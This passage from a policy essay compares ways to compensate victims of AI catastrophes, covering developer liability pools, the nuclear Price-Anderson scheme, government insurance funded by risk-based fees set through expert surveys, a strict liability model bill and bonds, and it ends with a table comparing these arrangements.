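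Friedman considers letting other developers pay before the responsible developer runs out of money, in case its failure would disrupt important safety work or hand its technology to someone worse. Such early payments would weaken the responsible developer's incentive to be careful. Friedman suggests treating them as loans, which would preserve some of that incentive if the developer survived to repay them.

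The proposal also depends on courts finding somebody liable. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes a different kind of pool: guarantee schemes, funded at least in part by the AI industry, that would compensate people whose lawsuits were likely to fail because nobody could have foreseen what the AI system did. Such a scheme could pay without a finding of liability, but there would be much less reason to charge one developer more than another.

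#### How American nuclear plants share the bill

The closest precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers accidents at American nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes two layers of cover. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With a possible 5% surcharge on those contributions, the two layers total a little over $16 billion.

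The first layer can pay quickly. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they didn't use. Families sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, but the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

The second layer, which no accident has reached, would take much longer to collect. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year. Collecting the full amount would therefore take between six and seven years.

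It also costs nothing until then, and the first layer is cheap. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year, or 0.3%, for its $500 million of insurance. The prices that insurers mentioned to Trout for AI are at least 20 times as high. The nuclear industry started without affordable insurance too, but it has had almost 70 years to build a record.

Every reactor owes the same amount in the second layer, so careless operators don't pay more. The Act also caps the industry's liability at the total of the two layers. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, and supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. Liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, and Congress would have to decide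 who paid for the rest.

There are far fewer frontier developers than reactors. Five developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million. To match the $15 billion in the nuclear scheme's second layer, each would have to pay $3 billion, possibly just after a crash in AI stocks. A bond could secure part of each developer's contribution in advance.

### The state as insurer

Governments usually cover losses beyond what companies can pay. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, observes that private insurance suits small harms with clear victims, while the state often has to step in for disasters such as nuclear accidents. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should support a private technology this way if it doesn't clearly provide a public good.

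In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that developers pay for government insurance against AI disasters. Anyone training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join the programme and pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the model had a 0.05% chance of causing it, the fee would be $500 million.

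The government once charged nuclear operators for a similar guarantee, but the fee was a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power, so operators could not lower it by running the plant more safely.

The government would survey experts every year, including those who work for AI developers, to estimate the risk from AI. It would pay them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Suppose 30% say that a disaster is likely, but the group predicted that only 20% would. The experts who gave that answer earn a bonus because it was more common than predicted. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people think it is, so each expert can expect to do best by answering honestly, provided that most of the others do too.

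Developers would still want to understate the risk. Trout proposes ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee and fining developers that collude. Disagreement among honest experts is harder to deal with. If half of them put the chance of the $1 trillion disaster at 0.01% and half at 1%, the fee could be anything from $100 million to $10 billion. Trout's sample question is about the danger from a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Careful and careless developers that used the same amount would then pay the same fee, so the survey would also need questions about individual developers.

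Trout would spend the fees on safety research. To favour projects that several developers support, Trout would use the same square-root formula as Chandra and colleagues' vote on AI agents. If four developers each give a project $1 million, the government adds $12 million, bringing the total to $16 million. It adds nothing if one developer gives the whole $4 million.

This could be a good way to fund research, but it leaves no savings for a disaster. The victims would depend on the government's ability to tax or borrow. A large government can cover a much bigger loss than any insurer could. To pay within a week, it would need the legislature to have approved the spending in advance, as Congress has for part of the American oil spill fund.

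### A strict liability law needs someone who can pay

None of these arrangements determines when a developer owes anything. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make a frontier developer liable for damages if its model caused a catastrophe, even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness for at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can accumulate over twelve months to reach these thresholds, so the law could cover a chatbot that contributed to many separate deaths.

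If several frontier developers helped build the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide it among themselves. Businesses that only use the model would not be liable under the Act, and a developer could not shift its liability to them by contract. The developer of an open-weight model would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of its release, even if someone else had modified it.

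According to the bill's findings, no single victim or downstream business could absorb or insure against harm on this scale. The bill does not address whether the developer could, and none of its nine sections requires insurance, a bond or any other proof of ability to pay.

Suppose a developer with $300 million causes $2 billion of harm, and the victims have a 30% chance of proving that it was careless. Suppose also that its parent company may have posted a $1 billion bond for it. If the victims can prove that the model caused the harm, and no other creditors take the money first, they can expect to receive:

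| | No bond | $1 billion bond |
|---|---|---|
| They must prove carelessness | $90 million | $390 million |
| Strict liability | $300 million | $1.3 billion |

Strict liability and the bond together do more for victims than the sum of what each does alone. Strict liability lets victims win cases they would otherwise probably lose, and the bond provides the money when the company can't pay. The developer and its parent can expect to lose what victims can expect to recover, so combining the two rules also gives them a stronger incentive to be careful.

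Lawmakers would have to match the bond's term to the period in which victims can sue. The bill gives victims six years from when they discovered the harm, or should have. Somebody hurt by an open-weight model five years after its release could therefore sue in the eleventh year. A bond that the regulator returned after three years would not be available to pay that claim.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits over mass harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Under such a law, a bond that paid compensation only when a court found the developer liable would pay nothing after many of the accidents it was meant to cover.

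### The four tests side by side

These arrangements can also be combined. A developer might lose its own $1 billion bond first, a mutual might pay the next $2 billion, and the other developers might share the rest up to a limit, much as nuclear operators do. The state would bear only the remaining losses. The yearly costs in the table are for $1 billion of cover in a year without an accident.

| Arrangement | Quick cash | Careless pay more | Very large losses | Yearly cost |
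|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable bond | Yes, if the rules release some before a ruling | Yes, up to the size of the bond, if it puts new money at risk | No | $60m to $100m for a developer short of cash, $40m or less for a rich one |
| Insurance | Often, unless the insurer disputes the claim | Yes, if the insurer inspects and adjusts the price | Up to about $20 billion at the very most, and far less for AI today | $60m to $100m, if anyone sells that much |
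| Catastrophe bond | Yes, with a measurable trigger | A little, through the surcharge | Perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion in time | $100m to $140m |
| Shared liability | No, unless developers pay in advance | Weakly, through pressure from competitors | Yes, if the other developers stay solvent | Almost nothing |
| State indemnity | Yes, if the legislature has approved the spending | Only if the fee reflects each developer's safety | Yes, at taxpayers' risk | Depends on the experts' estimates |
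| Strict liability alone | No | Yes, up to what the developer owns | No, beyond what the developer owns | Almost nothing |
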